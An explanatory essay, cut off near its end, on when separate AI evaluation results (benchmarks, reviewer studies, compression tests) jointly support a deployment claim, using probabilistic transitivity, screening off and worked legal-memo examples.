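# Whether results from separate stages of an AI evaluation jointly support a final claim

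## What it means for one evaluation to build on another

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system does under stated conditions. Most important systems go through several. A developer tests a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. An engineering team tests the product that contains the model, and researchers may later study the people who use it. Whoever decides on deployment usually wants to know whether the finished work will be good enough, which none of these tests measured.

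Suppose an AI system drafts research memos for lawyers, and a reviewer checks each draft before it goes out. One study finds a serious defect in 20 of every 100 drafts, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of the defects in the drafts they check. A manager multiplies the 20% defect rate by the 10% miss rate and concludes that about 2 memos in 100 will go out with a serious defect. Even if both studies were careful, this estimate depends on whether the drafts in the second study had the kinds of defects that this system produces in this kind of memo, and neither study checked this.

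The manager's conclusion is the final claim, which the combined results have to support. Evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable than it was without that evidence. Warrant is support strong enough for a declared use of the claim. The same two studies might therefore warrant a trial inside the office but fall well short of warranting court filings that nobody else reads.

### Composition, convergence and replacement

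Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes three relations that studies like these can have to one another. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Reynolds says the proposed scheme still needs a prospective study of whether evaluators who use it detect more failures or revise more claims.

In composition, the conclusion of one study serves as a premise for the next or supplies its population. The manager reasons this way. The draft study yields a defect rate, the review study starts with defects, and the final claim depends on both. The join is the point where an evaluator carries the conclusion of one study into the next.

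Studies can also converge, meaning that they bear on the same claim without any of them using another's result as an input. If a panel of lawyers and an automated checker both rate the same system's drafts highly, their agreement can strengthen the claim that the drafts are good, but it provides no evidence about which errors reviewers catch. How much the agreement strengthens the claim depends on how separate the studies were. Tests that draw on the same source materials, for example, are not independent.

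In replacement, direct evidence from the target setting supports the final claim, so the claim no longer depends on the earlier result. The office could sample its finished memos and count the defects. If the sample is large enough and comes from the right requests, the claim about finished memos is just as well supported without the draft study. Reynolds thinks this is often the better course, because the office can determine whether its own workflow is acceptable without settling the broader question of what the model can do, which the sample doesn't help answer.

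People who report on AI products often say that they have a benchmark result "plus local validation", a phrase that can describe any of the three relations. If the office tries several drafting systems on the same requests and checks whether those with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, the study tests a link between the benchmark and the office's own work, so it can form part of a composition. If the office instead tests one system in one fixed configuration, the benchmark score is the same for every request and cannot explain why one memo came out badly and another well. The local study then replaces the benchmark for the purpose at hand. The two results might also converge if both bear on some narrower claim, such as the system's ability to summarize a statute accurately. Sometimes, though, a report cites both results because both sound favorable, and they have no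 evidential connection.

Part of this scheme is older than AI evaluation. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) describes how informal logicians distinguish serial arguments, in which one conclusion becomes a premise for the next, from convergent arguments, in which separate reasons bear on a single conclusion. Replacement has no obvious counterpart in informal logic, probably because it concerns which evidence a claim still needs once better evidence is available.

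### Describing the two ends of a study

Whether one study can build on another depends on what each is about, which ordinary descriptions tend to hide. The "legal tasks" in a benchmark may differ from those a law office performs, and "the model" a developer tests may differ from the one a customer uses. Reynolds asks evaluators to fill in five fields for the cases a study starts from, and again for the cases its conclusion reaches. The object is the system or workflow under test. The population is the rule for including cases, not just a list of the cases that came up. Conditions include prompts, tools, databases, scoring and instructions to reviewers. The outcome is what the evaluators recorded, and the period covers the span of time and the version of the system.

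Here is how the fields might look at the join between the draft study and the review study, with details made up for illustration.

| Field | What the draft study concludes about | What the review study starts from |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model connected to a legal database |
| Population | Short questions with the source text supplied | Research requests from the office's own log |
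| Conditions | Fixed prompt, no search | Live search, the vendor's default prompt |
| Outcome | Answer matches a reference answer | Draft contains a fabricated citation |
| Period | The March version | The September version |

Both columns could accurately be labeled "quality of AI legal drafts", yet they differ in every row. Each difference needs a bridge, which is separate evidence showing either that the difference does not undermine the final claim or how it changes the result.

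Evaluators can easily underrate differences in the object they test. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a 2026 position paper, reports a test in which the same scaffold (the software and instructions around a model) raised one model's score on one measure to the top of the scale but left another model's score unchanged. A result for a bare model is therefore weak evidence about the model inside a given product, and the paper recommends that evaluators report the whole configuration they tested.

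The population of outputs being evaluated can change between stages even if the system stays the same. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI assurance in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the software sends only some drafts to a reviewer, that reviewer sees a different population from the one scored in the study of drafts. The paper's experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe reviewers' decisions, so it is relevant to how outputs are routed but does not show how well the review works.

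A claim such as "the model has general reasoning ability" cannot fill the fields, because it names no population of cases and no recorded outcome. It may be true, and it may help explain why a system does well, but a later study cannot build on it until someone shows how the ability relates to an observable result in a stated set of cases.

### Two ways for a chain to fail

An endpoint mismatch occurs when the subject of the earlier study's conclusion differs from the later study's starting point in any of the five fields. Reynolds calls this "spurious adjacency" and gives a constructed example. A model answers 90% of held-out legal questions correctly when the questions come with their source text. Lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. But the product also omits a controlling case on 20% of requests, the remaining citations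 do not reveal the gap, and the review procedure does not require a fresh search. One in five finished memos is therefore seriously defective, even though both original results remain true. The benchmark did not test searching and the review study did not count omissions, so multiplying 90% by 99% does not produce a meaningful number.

Something similar has happened with real products. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucination (fabricated or unsupported content) because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, whose 2025 evaluation Reynolds cites, then found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had inferred the accuracy of the finished answer from a property of one component, without observations linking the two.

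Transmission failure is harder to spot. The two studies match where they connect, but support for the first conclusion does not carry over to the final claim. Suppose several systems draft memos for the same requests, a benchmark score predicts how often each system's drafts are defective, and reviewers catch 90% of the defects across the whole pool. The studies match on all five fields. Suppose also that the high-scoring systems mostly fail by omitting an authority, which reviewers tend to miss, while the low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers tend to catch. The 90% figure then overstates what review achieves for the systems that the benchmark ranks highest. The type of error is an effect modifier, a variable that changes the size or direction of a relation, and the pooled catch rate averages over it. This failure cannot occur if the benchmark score adds no information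 about the final outcome once the draft outcome is known.

This case could also be called an endpoint mismatch, because "draft defect" was too broad an outcome and a more detailed record would have shown the difference. Reynolds accepts this and treats the more detailed record as a repair. So the classification depends on how much detail the evaluators recorded. The distinction still matters in practice, because anyone can find an endpoint mismatch by comparing two completed records, whereas finding a transmission failure takes knowledge of how reviewers work and how systems go wrong.

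Behind both cases stands what Reynolds calls a non-composition principle:

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, $\mathrm{Warr}$ means "has warrant for the declared use", and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the inference that runs $C_1$ first and then $C_2$. Even if each inference has warrant on its own, the two run in sequence may not. The formula applies only when the first inference ends where the second begins. If their endpoints don't match, they can't be run in sequence until someone supplies a bridging inference. A single counterexample is enough to establish the principle, and it gives no estimate of how often real chains of inference fail.

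*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) offers its own formal test for a related question, whether benchmark evidence alone determines a deployment decision. The evidence is sufficient only when all possible situations with the same benchmark record call for the same decision. Suppose two offices run drafting systems with identical records, but only the first has reviewers who search for missing cases. Release might be right in the first office and wrong in the second, and no benchmark score, however high, could distinguish them. The test applies to a single body of evidence and does not establish when a second, such as a review study, properly connects to the first.

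### Kane's account of validity and the weakest link

Researchers in educational testing have dealt with chains of inference for decades, and Reynolds builds on the field's leading account, Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Kane holds that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, not to the test itself. An evaluator first sets out the inferences and assumptions that lead from test responses to a conclusion or decision, which Kane calls the interpretation/use argument. The evaluator then judges whether that argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible, with more ambitious claims needing more support.

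*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework, lists four inferences. When a trainee performs a medical procedure on a simulator, an examiner scores the performance (scoring), infers from the score how the trainee performs in the test setting generally (generalization), infers from that how the trainee performs with real patients (extrapolation), and acts on the result (implications). Any of these steps may be unjustified. Kane adds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it, so good evidence that a score measures drafting skill would not by itself support the decision to release the memos.

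Kane also writes that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", so strong evidence for one part does not make up for weakness elsewhere. The remark goes back to *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments*, in which Crooks, Kane and Cohen (1996) divided an assessment into eight linked stages, from administering the tasks to the impact on students. They observed that evaluators are tempted to strengthen the links that are easy to quantify, and argued that this gains nothing unless the weakest link also improves. In the memo example, evaluators would be tempted to score another thousand drafts without studying the reviewers.

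One could object that the non-composition principle adds nothing, because a complete argument in Kane's sense already states every assumption between the test and the decision, including those that connect one stage to the next. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), which applies Kane's account to machine-learning benchmarks, does require evaluators to specify conditions that make every substep of an inference valid. An evaluator who followed this requirement strictly would have to ask whether the draft study and the review study concern the same defects.

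Reynolds concedes most of this and says that the principle does not identify a gap in Kane's theory, but replies that the weakest-link remark assumes the studies form a chain, in which each study starts from the conclusion of the one before. This has to be established before asking which link is weakest, because strengthening the weakest study will not help if the studies do not form a chain.

The objection looks right in theory, but the reply has more force as a point about practice. The eight stages that Crooks and colleagues describe belong to one assessment of the same students, and the examiner adds up the same scores that the markers have just awarded. The procedure therefore provides much of the continuity, although the step from the test to the wider world still needs its own evidence. Separate AI studies lack this continuity. Often nobody planned them as a sequence or wrote the complete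 argument that would have shown where they need to connect.

### Who can see which part of the chain

AI systems are prone to this problem because one component ends up in many products and workplaces, and different organizations hold the evidence about each. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) identifies six types of actor in AI evaluation, which differ in their goals, access to information and rights to decide. The division that matters most for connecting one study to another is between developers and deployers, where deployers are the organizations that put a system to use.

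A developer can identify the exact model version it tested, release or give controlled access to the questions and prompts, report individual results as well as averages, and say which later product changes would make the results out of date. It cannot see which requests a particular law office receives or how carefully its lawyers read. The office can sample its own requests, score drafts before and after review, and record whether a defect reached a client, but it may not know that the vendor has replaced the model. Reynolds concludes that neither can validate the whole chain alone. The office needs notice of changes and enough detail to keep the tested configuration fixed, and the developer needs reports of failures that its own tests did not represent. If the developer publishes only an average score, it leaves out the error types the office would need to predict what its reviewers will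 miss.

Outside testers could in principle examine both sides, but developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Access to a model's outputs alone is not enough for many rigorous audits, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even a tester with good access to the model cannot tell from a product name how a particular office reviews its drafts.

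The difficulty grows with systems that plan, use tools and act over many steps. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating such systems, describes a "decomposition mismatch". Conventional software testing assumes that evidence about components, together with tests of a limited set of interactions, supports claims about the whole system, but failures in these systems often arise from the way the planner, memory, tools and users work together. The review offers this as a conceptual contrast and did not derive it from its counts of the literature. If the contrast is right, every component could pass its tests while the interactions that cause many of the failures go untested.

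Reynolds divides responsibility the same way. Developers are responsible for the uses they advertise and for foreseeable failures where stages connect, while deployers are responsible for their own decisions and for the evidence that only they can collect. If one party cannot get what it needs from the other, the claim should stay conditional, and neither party should assume that nothing has changed. For some claims, no one can take responsibility. If neither the vendor nor the law office can observe whether a defective memo harmed a client, a claim about harm to clients is not ready for testing. Reynolds counts the lack of a responsible party as a defect in the argument itself.

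## When support passes from one stage to the next

Even if the draft study and the review study match in all five fields, support may not pass from one stage to the next. If a high benchmark score makes a clean draft more likely, and a clean draft makes a clean memo more likely, that does not guarantee that a high score makes a clean memo more likely. The inference would be valid if each link were a logical entailment, because if p entails q and q entails r, then p entails r, but these links only raise probabilities.

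Roche (2012), in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, illustrates the failure with a card drawn at random from a standard deck. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from one half to one. Learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from one quarter to one half. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond from one quarter to zero.

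*Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* borrows a less artificial example from the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji. Academic philosophers are more likely than other people to have doctorates, and people with doctorates are more likely to be well paid. It does not follow that academic philosophers are more likely to be well paid, because they may earn less than other people with doctorates. Evaluations can go wrong in the same way. A review study measures what happens to clean and defective drafts in general, but the system an office wants to buy may produce clean or defective drafts that are atypical.

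### Screening off and two weaker conditions

Shogenji identified a condition that rules out this failure in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003). The condition is that q screens off p from r:

$$P(r \mid q \wedge p) = P(r \mid q) \quad \text{and} \quad P(r \mid \neg q \wedge p) = P(r \mid \neg q)$$

The vertical bar means "given", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". In words, q screens off p from r when, once an evaluator knows whether q is true, learning p does not change the probability of r. For the memos, this means that once the office knows whether a draft has a defect, knowing which system wrote it does not help predict whether the finished memo will have one. If p supports q, q supports r, and q screens off p from r, then p supports r.

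The proof treats the probability of r given p as a weighted average of the probability of r when q is true and the probability of r when q is false. The weights are the probabilities, given p, that q is true and that it is false. Under screening off, p does not affect the two probabilities of r and can change only the weights. Since p makes q more probable, and r is more probable when q is true, the average rises. The card example does not meet the screening-off condition, because a red card has an even chance of being a diamond, but a red card that is a heart has no chance of being one.

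The argument does not require screening off. Roche showed that support still passes if the two equals signs become "greater than or equal to", so p may affect r directly as long as it does not lower r's probability in either group. Suppose a reliable daughter reports that the neighbor has bought a Ferrari. Her report makes it more likely that the car is a sports car, mainly because it is probably a Ferrari. But even if the car is not a Ferrari, her report still counts in favor of a sports car, because the cars people mistake for Ferraris are other sports cars. Screening off therefore fails, but support still passes. A drafting system would meet Roche's condition if it made fewer defects than its rivals and its defects were also easier to catch.

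How much further the condition can stretch is easiest to see from an identity that Shogenji derived in 2017:

$$\begin{aligned} P(r \mid p) - P(r) = {} & [P(r \mid q \wedge p) - P(r \mid q)]\,P(q \mid p) \\ & + [P(r \mid \neg q \wedge p) - P(r \mid \neg q)]\,P(\neg q \mid p) \\ & + \frac{[P(q \mid p) - P(q)]\,[P(r \mid q) - P(r)]}{1 - P(q)} \end{aligned}$$

The left side is the support that p gives r, measured as the rise in r's probability. The top line on the right covers the cases where q is true. It takes the probability of r given both p and q, subtracts the probability of r given q, and multiplies the difference by the probability of q given p. The middle line does the same for the cases where q is false. These two lines, the side terms, capture any bearing that p has on r apart from its effect on q.

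The last line is the support that passes through q, called the relayed support. Dividing $P(r \mid q) - P(r)$ by $1 - P(q)$ gives $P(r \mid q) - P(r \mid \neg q)$, so the relayed support is the amount by which p raises the probability of q, multiplied by the difference q makes to the probability of r. It is positive whenever p supports q and q supports r.

Screening off sets both side terms to zero, and Roche's condition keeps both from being negative. The identity makes clear that it would be enough for their sum not to be negative. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, trace this line of work back to a 1983 proof by Eells and Sober about probabilistic causes, and credit Suppes with a generalization in 1986. The same two philosophers have also proposed a still weaker condition, under which the side terms may add up to a negative number, provided that some fixed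 fraction of the relayed support survives:

$$P(r \mid p) - P(r) \;\geq\; \varepsilon \times \text{relayed support}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1$$

The condition includes the fraction $\varepsilon$ because requiring only that the left side be positive would be circular. Even with the fraction, anyone who can check the condition exactly already knows whether p supports r, so the condition is most useful to an evaluator who cannot measure the side terms but can argue that they are small.

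A comparison of 700 operations to remove kidney stones meets this weaker condition and shows a danger in it. A less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, but open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because surgeons used it mostly on small stones, which are easier to remove. Learning that a patient had this procedure raises the probability of success because it makes a small stone more likely, so support passes through the size of the stone. But a patient with a stone of known size would have been better off with open surgery. A drafting system that receives mostly easy requests could look good for the same reason. Reynolds therefore treats this kind of composition as prediction and says that causal claims need more.

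Evaluators also have to track whether each link is positive or negative. *Transitivity and partial screening off* points out that screening off does not make negative evidence transitive. If a low benchmark score makes a clean draft less likely, and a clean draft makes a long review less likely, then under screening off the low score makes a long review more likely, because the product of two negative differences is positive.

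### A forecast that reverses the ranking

Reynolds's case of the fluent high-scoring systems has no numbers for the individual systems, so the ones here are hypothetical. Suppose a benchmark ranks system H above system L, and an office gives each of them 2,000 requests. H produces a defective draft on 10% of requests and L on 30%. Of H's defects, 80% are omitted authorities, while 90% of L's are invented citations. Reviewers catch 20% of the omissions and 95% of the invented citations, whichever system made them. Each defective draft has one defect, and reviewers introduce none.

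| | System H | System L |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that omit an authority | 160 | 60 |
| Drafts that invent a citation | 40 | 540 |
| Omissions caught | 32 | 12 |
| Invented citations caught | 38 | 513 |
| Share of all defects caught | 35% | 87.5% |
| Defective memos that go out | 130 (6.5%) | 75 (3.75%) |
| Forecast from the pooled catch rate | 51 (2.6%) | 154 (7.7%) |

Across both systems, reviewers catch 595 of 800 defects, or 74.4%. An evaluator who has only this figure from the review study will multiply each system's draft defect rate by the 25.6% of defects that reviewers miss. This predicts that 2.6% of H's memos and 7.7% of L's will be defective, so the office buys H. After review, 6.5% of H's memos are actually defective, compared with 3.75% of L's.

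The office could not detect this error from the pooled data. The two forecasts assign most of the defective memos to the wrong system, but they add up to 205, the number that actually go out, so a check against the overall defect rate would appear to confirm the method.

We can apply the identity to a request picked at random from the 4,000, where p is "the draft came from H", q is "the draft has no defect" and r is "the memo has no defect". H's drafts are clean 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the two systems together, so p supports q. A clean draft always leads to a clean memo, compared with 94.9% of all drafts, so q supports r. Knowing p raises the probability of a clean draft by 0.10, and the probability of a clean memo is 0.256 higher after a clean draft than after a defective one. The relayed support is the product of these two differences, 0.0256.

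The side term for clean drafts is zero, since every clean draft stays clean. For defective drafts it is not. Reviewers rescue 35% of H's defective drafts and 74.4% of defective drafts overall, and 10% of H's drafts are defective, so this term is $(0.35 - 0.744) \times 0.10 = -0.0394$. Adding the two gives

$$P(r \mid p) - P(r) = 0.0256 - 0.0394 = -0.0138$$

Learning that a memo began with H therefore lowers the probability that it is clean, even though p supports q and q supports r.

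In the example, H can come out ahead even if reviewers are not equally good with both systems. If they caught 70% of H's defects, only 3% of its memos would be defective and H would be the better choice. The side term would still be negative, at -0.0131, but the relayed support of 0.0169 would outweigh it. The two systems break even at a catch rate of 62.5% for H. At 70%, however, the pooled method would forecast a defect rate of 1.7% for H, little more than half the true rate. The weaker conditions are enough for a claim about direction, such as "H gives better memos than L", but not for a claim about the size of the difference, which an office with a fixed tolerance for defects also needs.

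### What the review study would have to report

Reynolds states the same requirement as an equation for prediction. Write B for the benchmark result, D for the state of the draft and Z for the state of the finished memo, where every probability refers to a system and a request picked at random from the target population:

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(D = d \mid B) \times P(Z \mid B, D = d)$$

To predict the memo from the benchmark result, an evaluator takes each possible state of the draft, multiplies its probability given the benchmark result, $P(D \mid B)$, by the probability of the final outcome given both the draft and the benchmark result, $P(Z \mid B, D)$, and adds up the products. The draft study can supply $P(D \mid B)$, but the review study usually supplies $P(Z \mid D)$, which ignores where the draft came from. $P(Z \mid D)$ can replace $P(Z \mid B, D)$ if the draft screens off the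 benchmark result from review, meaning that the benchmark result carries no further information about review once the state of the draft is known. Otherwise, as Reynolds notes, the substitution gives the right answer only if the errors happen to cancel in the sum.

In Shogenji's identity, the side terms add up to that error, the difference between the true probability and the one the evaluator gets by substituting. For H they total -0.0394, the gap of 3.9 percentage points between the forecast of 2.6% and the true rate of 6.5%. A reviewer who finds polished prose more convincing could produce such a gap even if every measurement were accurate.

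Reynolds allows a more detailed record, and splitting "defective" into types of defect completely solves the problem in the example. D now has three values: clean, omitted authority and invented citation. Reviewers miss 80% of omissions and 5% of invented citations from either system, so the type of defect screens off the system. H omits an authority in 8% of its drafts and invents a citation in 2%, so the share of its drafts with a defect that reviewers miss is $0.08 \times 0.80 + 0.02 \times 0.05$, or 6.5%. For L, the share is $0.03 \times 0.80 + 0.27 \times 0.05$, or 3.75%.

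Two types of defect are enough in the example because reviewers treat every omission alike. If H's omissions were also subtler than L's, two types would be too few, and the forecast for H would again be too optimistic. But types can't be added indefinitely, because each one leaves fewer drafts from which to estimate a catch rate. An evaluator who measures a separate catch rate for each system, using that system's own drafts before and after review, has already observed how many of its memos are defective and no longer needs the chain. Adding types therefore helps only if someone who knows the work picks the few distinctions that affect the catch rate.

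### Support weakens along a chain

Screening off guarantees that some support passes from one stage to the next, but not how much. Roche and Shogenji (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove that if p supports q, q supports r, and q screens off p from r, then p supports r less than it supports q. The result holds not only when support is measured as a difference in probability, but on any measure that obeys the weak law of likelihood. By this law, evidence favors hypothesis A over hypothesis B if the evidence is more probable when A is true than when B is true, and less probable when A is false than when B is false. They relate the result to the data-processing inequality in information theory, according to which processing a signal cannot add information about its source.

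Suppose that a good result at one stage makes a good result at the next 90% probable, and that a bad result leaves only a 10% chance of a good one. If $P(q \mid p) = 0.9$, $P(r \mid q) = 0.9$ and $P(r \mid \neg q) = 0.1$, then under screening off

$$P(r \mid p) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If q and r each had an initial probability of one half, p raises the probability of q by 0.40 and that of r by 0.32. Another stage with the same rates would lower the probability to 0.756, and one more would lower it to 0.705. Each stage keeps 80% of the support it receives, because 0.8 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. The loss at a stage therefore depends on how much its outcome varies with its input, and a stage with a high success rate can still lose much of the support. For example, if reviewers fixed almost everything, nearly all memos would be clean, and the quality of the drafts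 would be a poor guide to the quality of the memos.

People often estimate a pipeline's accuracy by multiplying the success rates of its stages, which here gives 0.81. This leaves out the 1% of cases that recover after a bad intermediate result. Roche cites a 1970 theorem by the philosopher Mary Hesse, under which such a product is a lower bound on the probability of r given p, if p does not reduce the chance of r when q is true. But the bound does not show that p supports r, because it can hold even when p makes r less likely. For example, a red card is more likely than a random card to be a heart, and a heart cannot be a diamond. The bound holds for "not a diamond", but a red card is more likely than a random card to be a diamond.

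### When each link clears the bar and the chain does not

Most decisions need warrant, not just a rise in probability. The office wants memos that are probably clean, not just somewhat more likely to be clean than before. Philosophers have studied several versions of warrant. One requires support and a probability above some threshold, another requires substantial support, and a third requires both.

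None of these threshold requirements carries over reliably from one stage to the next, even under screening off. With the numbers above, the probability of q given p and the probability of r given q are both 0.9, which meets a threshold of 0.85, but the probability of r given p is only 0.82. If the requirement is instead a rise in probability of at least 0.35, each link passes with a rise of 0.40, but the chain fails with a rise of 0.32. Douven showed in 2011 that high probability does not reliably carry over. Roche (2015), in *Evidential support, transitivity, and screening-off*, then proved that requiring a substantial degree of support, with or without high probability, does not solve the problem. The proof covers every threshold and every measure of support that meets two mild conditions.

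Roche's result gives Reynolds's non-composition principle a second basis. The legal example depends on an overlooked effect modifier, which more careful work might have caught. Roche's result applies even when there is no effect modifier to overlook. Two studies may each meet an office's standard but together fall short of it, because each stage adds some uncertainty. An office that wants 85% confidence in the finished memos therefore has to require more than 85% at each stage, and it has to consider the whole chain to work out how much more.

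*Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* identifies one favorable case, in which q entails r. Then r is at least as probable as q whatever the evidence, so if q is highly probable, r is too. In the example of the two systems, reviewers never spoil a clean draft, so a clean draft guarantees a clean memo. Since 90% of H's drafts are clean, at least 90% of its memos must be, and the actual figure is 93.5%. The draft study therefore warrants the claim that nine in ten of H's memos will be clean. It does not warrant choosing H over L, because coming from H still makes a memo less likely to be clean. The paper gives a similar example from a zoo. An animal that looks like a zebra is very probably not a mule in disguise, yet its looks make the disguise slightly more likely, since a disguised mule would look exactly like that. If q entails r and the condition that Roche proved sufficient also holds,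 evidence that raises the probability of q also raises the probability of r.

All of these calculations treat the rates as known, but Reynolds requires evaluators to carry uncertainty and dependence from each study into the next. Suppose the office tests H on 200 requests and 20 of the drafts are defective. If reviewers catch 7 of them, the estimated catch rate is 35%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 15% to 59%. Even if the draft defect rate were exactly 10%, the share of defective memos could be anywhere from 4% to 8.5%. Better systems produce fewer defects, which leaves evaluators with less evidence about how well review works. Reusing material makes the problem worse. As Reynolds says, twenty outputs from one build of a model are not twenty systems, and errors that both studies share will not average out.

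### What the earlier report has to preserve

Splitting defects by type corrected the forecast for H and L because both studies had recorded the type. A report that gives only a total makes that repair impossible. Reynolds uses two statistics to show how much a total can conceal. Suppose an evaluator scores the same $N$ items under a baseline condition and an altered one, and let $\delta_i$ be the change in the score of item $i$. The net change $L$ and the mean absolute item change, or instability (INS), are

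$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i \qquad \mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_i|$$

If one item improves by 0.20 and another gets worse by 0.20, the net change is zero and the instability is 0.20. A report that gives both figures shows readers that gains and losses canceled.

The instability measure comes from *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), which tested eight models on four benchmarks with and without long strings of made-up words in front of the questions. Each model answered every question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it. Reynolds reports that across these 32 comparisons, accuracy changed by a median of 0.68 percentage points in either direction, while the median instability, which is the average change in the scores of individual questions, was 6.78 points.

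The net figure fits the main results that Zhang and colleagues report, but the instability figure fits their uncorrected values, which include sampling noise. Even if the extra text had no effect, two sets of 20 answers would often differ by chance, and taking absolute values counts every chance difference as movement. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise by resampling the answers given without the extra text, and then subtract it. Their corrected values have a median of about 0.04, so individual questions typically moved by about six times the net change, rather than the ten times that Reynolds's figures suggest. The 32 comparisons also share questions and related models, so, as Reynolds acknowledges, they describe one dataset and not evaluations in general.

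The remaining changes in accuracy are substantial and hard to predict. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, stayed the same to one decimal place, but its accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the tenth of questions where it lost most. Each model's pattern of changes was fairly repeatable, but the patterns differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on that benchmark, so a buyer could not use one model's results to predict which questions another would do worse on. Most of the models ran without step-by-step reasoning and the rest with as little as possible. Prompting GPT-4.1 to reason first reduced the 19.7-point loss to 6.4 points, so the main results probably overstate the problem for systems that reason before they answer.

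The kinds of error may matter more to a later review study than the number of questions whose results changed. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify GPT-5.4's errors on questions where the extra text made a large difference. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors that appeared with the extra text and 37% of those that disappeared. Accuracy could stay the same while calculation mistakes became a larger share of the errors. Reviewers would then catch more or fewer errors depending on whether they check the arithmetic.

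Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has similar effects. Across 1,707 comparisons in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a median of 12% of items switched between correct and incorrect, while accuracy changed by a median of 2.2 points. Newer compression methods changed far fewer items, but the ratio between the two figures stayed at about five. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) finds smaller effects in reward models, which judge the outputs of other models. One reward model reversed 3% of its decisions after compression, while its accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.34 points. Reversals were most frequent on the hard cases, where a later study is most likely to rely on the judge.

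Breaking a score down by category helps if the categories are well chosen. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) compressed several models and retested them on a bias benchmark that mixes ambiguous questions with questions that can be answered from the text. After compression, a Gemma model's accuracy rose by 0.3 points on the ambiguous questions and fell by 14.4 on the others. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by 9.1 points on the ambiguous questions and changed little on the others. A buyer whose users mostly ask ambiguous questions would rank the effects of compression differently than the overall scores suggest.

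Statistics that measure change miss items that fail under both conditions. Reynolds demonstrates this with simulated data in which the same items do badly before and after an alteration. The estimated change among the most affected tenth of items was almost zero (0.0013), while the estimated loss among the riskiest tenth was 0.79 on a scale from zero to one. If a later claim concerns how many defective memos reach clients, the earlier report has to give the absolute failure rate as well as its stability.

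Developers can keep this information without publishing everything. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) proposes a compact format for when a provider replaces one model with another. The evaluator runs each item several times on both models, then reports the change in the average score, the share of items that reliably improved, and the share that reliably got worse. An item counts only if its change is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, which addresses the noise that inflated the uncorrected figures above. But this format does not record the type of error, so it would not have prevented the office from buying H.

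Reynolds's fuller list of what to retain includes the score and output for each item, the prompts and tools, repeated answers, the scorer's decisions, the exact model build, and which items share a source or template. If the material is confidential, an independent auditor or a secure environment may be enough, because the standard is whether someone can check the later claim. For H and L, the draft study could keep every memo private and publish four numbers, the rates of omissions and invented citations for each system. The review study would have to add the share of each error type that its reviewers caught. If the reviewers had logged only that they corrected a draft, and nobody had kept the versions from before and after, the office would have to rerun the review study.

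## Testing support by removing or reversing an earlier result

When a report cites several studies, a reader needs a way to find out whether each of them contributes to the conclusion. Reynolds suggests asking whether the later claim would have support if the earlier study did not exist. If it would, the relation may be replacement or convergence rather than composition. A yes-or-no answer is too coarse, however, because one link of a chain often gives the final claim a little support by itself. The removal test becomes exact if an evaluator compares two probabilities. With $F$ for the final claim, $E_1$ for the earlier result and $E_2$ for the later one, the marginal contribution of the earlier result is

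$$P(F \mid E_1 \wedge E_2) - P(F \mid E_2)$$

Both terms include the later result, so the difference between them measures what the earlier result adds to the later one. A difference of zero means the earlier result adds nothing, and a negative difference means it counts against the claim.

### The pattern for each relation

Suppose the law office wants to claim that fewer than 3% of finished memos will have a serious defect, and it initially gives this claim a probability of 0.50. The office can't infer much about finished memos from the draft study's 20% defect rate until it knows how many defects survive review. The review study's 90% catch rate would leave 1% of memos defective if a tenth of the drafts had defects, but 5% if half of them did. Together, the two results give an estimated defect rate of about 2% for finished memos. Either result alone might raise the office's probability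 to 0.55, and both together might raise it to 0.90.

When results converge on a claim, it helps to measure each by its Bayes factor, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Each result multiplies the odds on the claim by its Bayes factor. Suppose a partner's spot check of finished memos has a Bayes factor of 4 and a count of client complaints has one of 5. If the odds start even, the spot check alone raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and the complaint count alone raises them to 5 to 1, or 0.83. Together they raise the odds to 20 to 1, or 0.95. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. They would not be independent if the partner had picked memos that clients had complained about.

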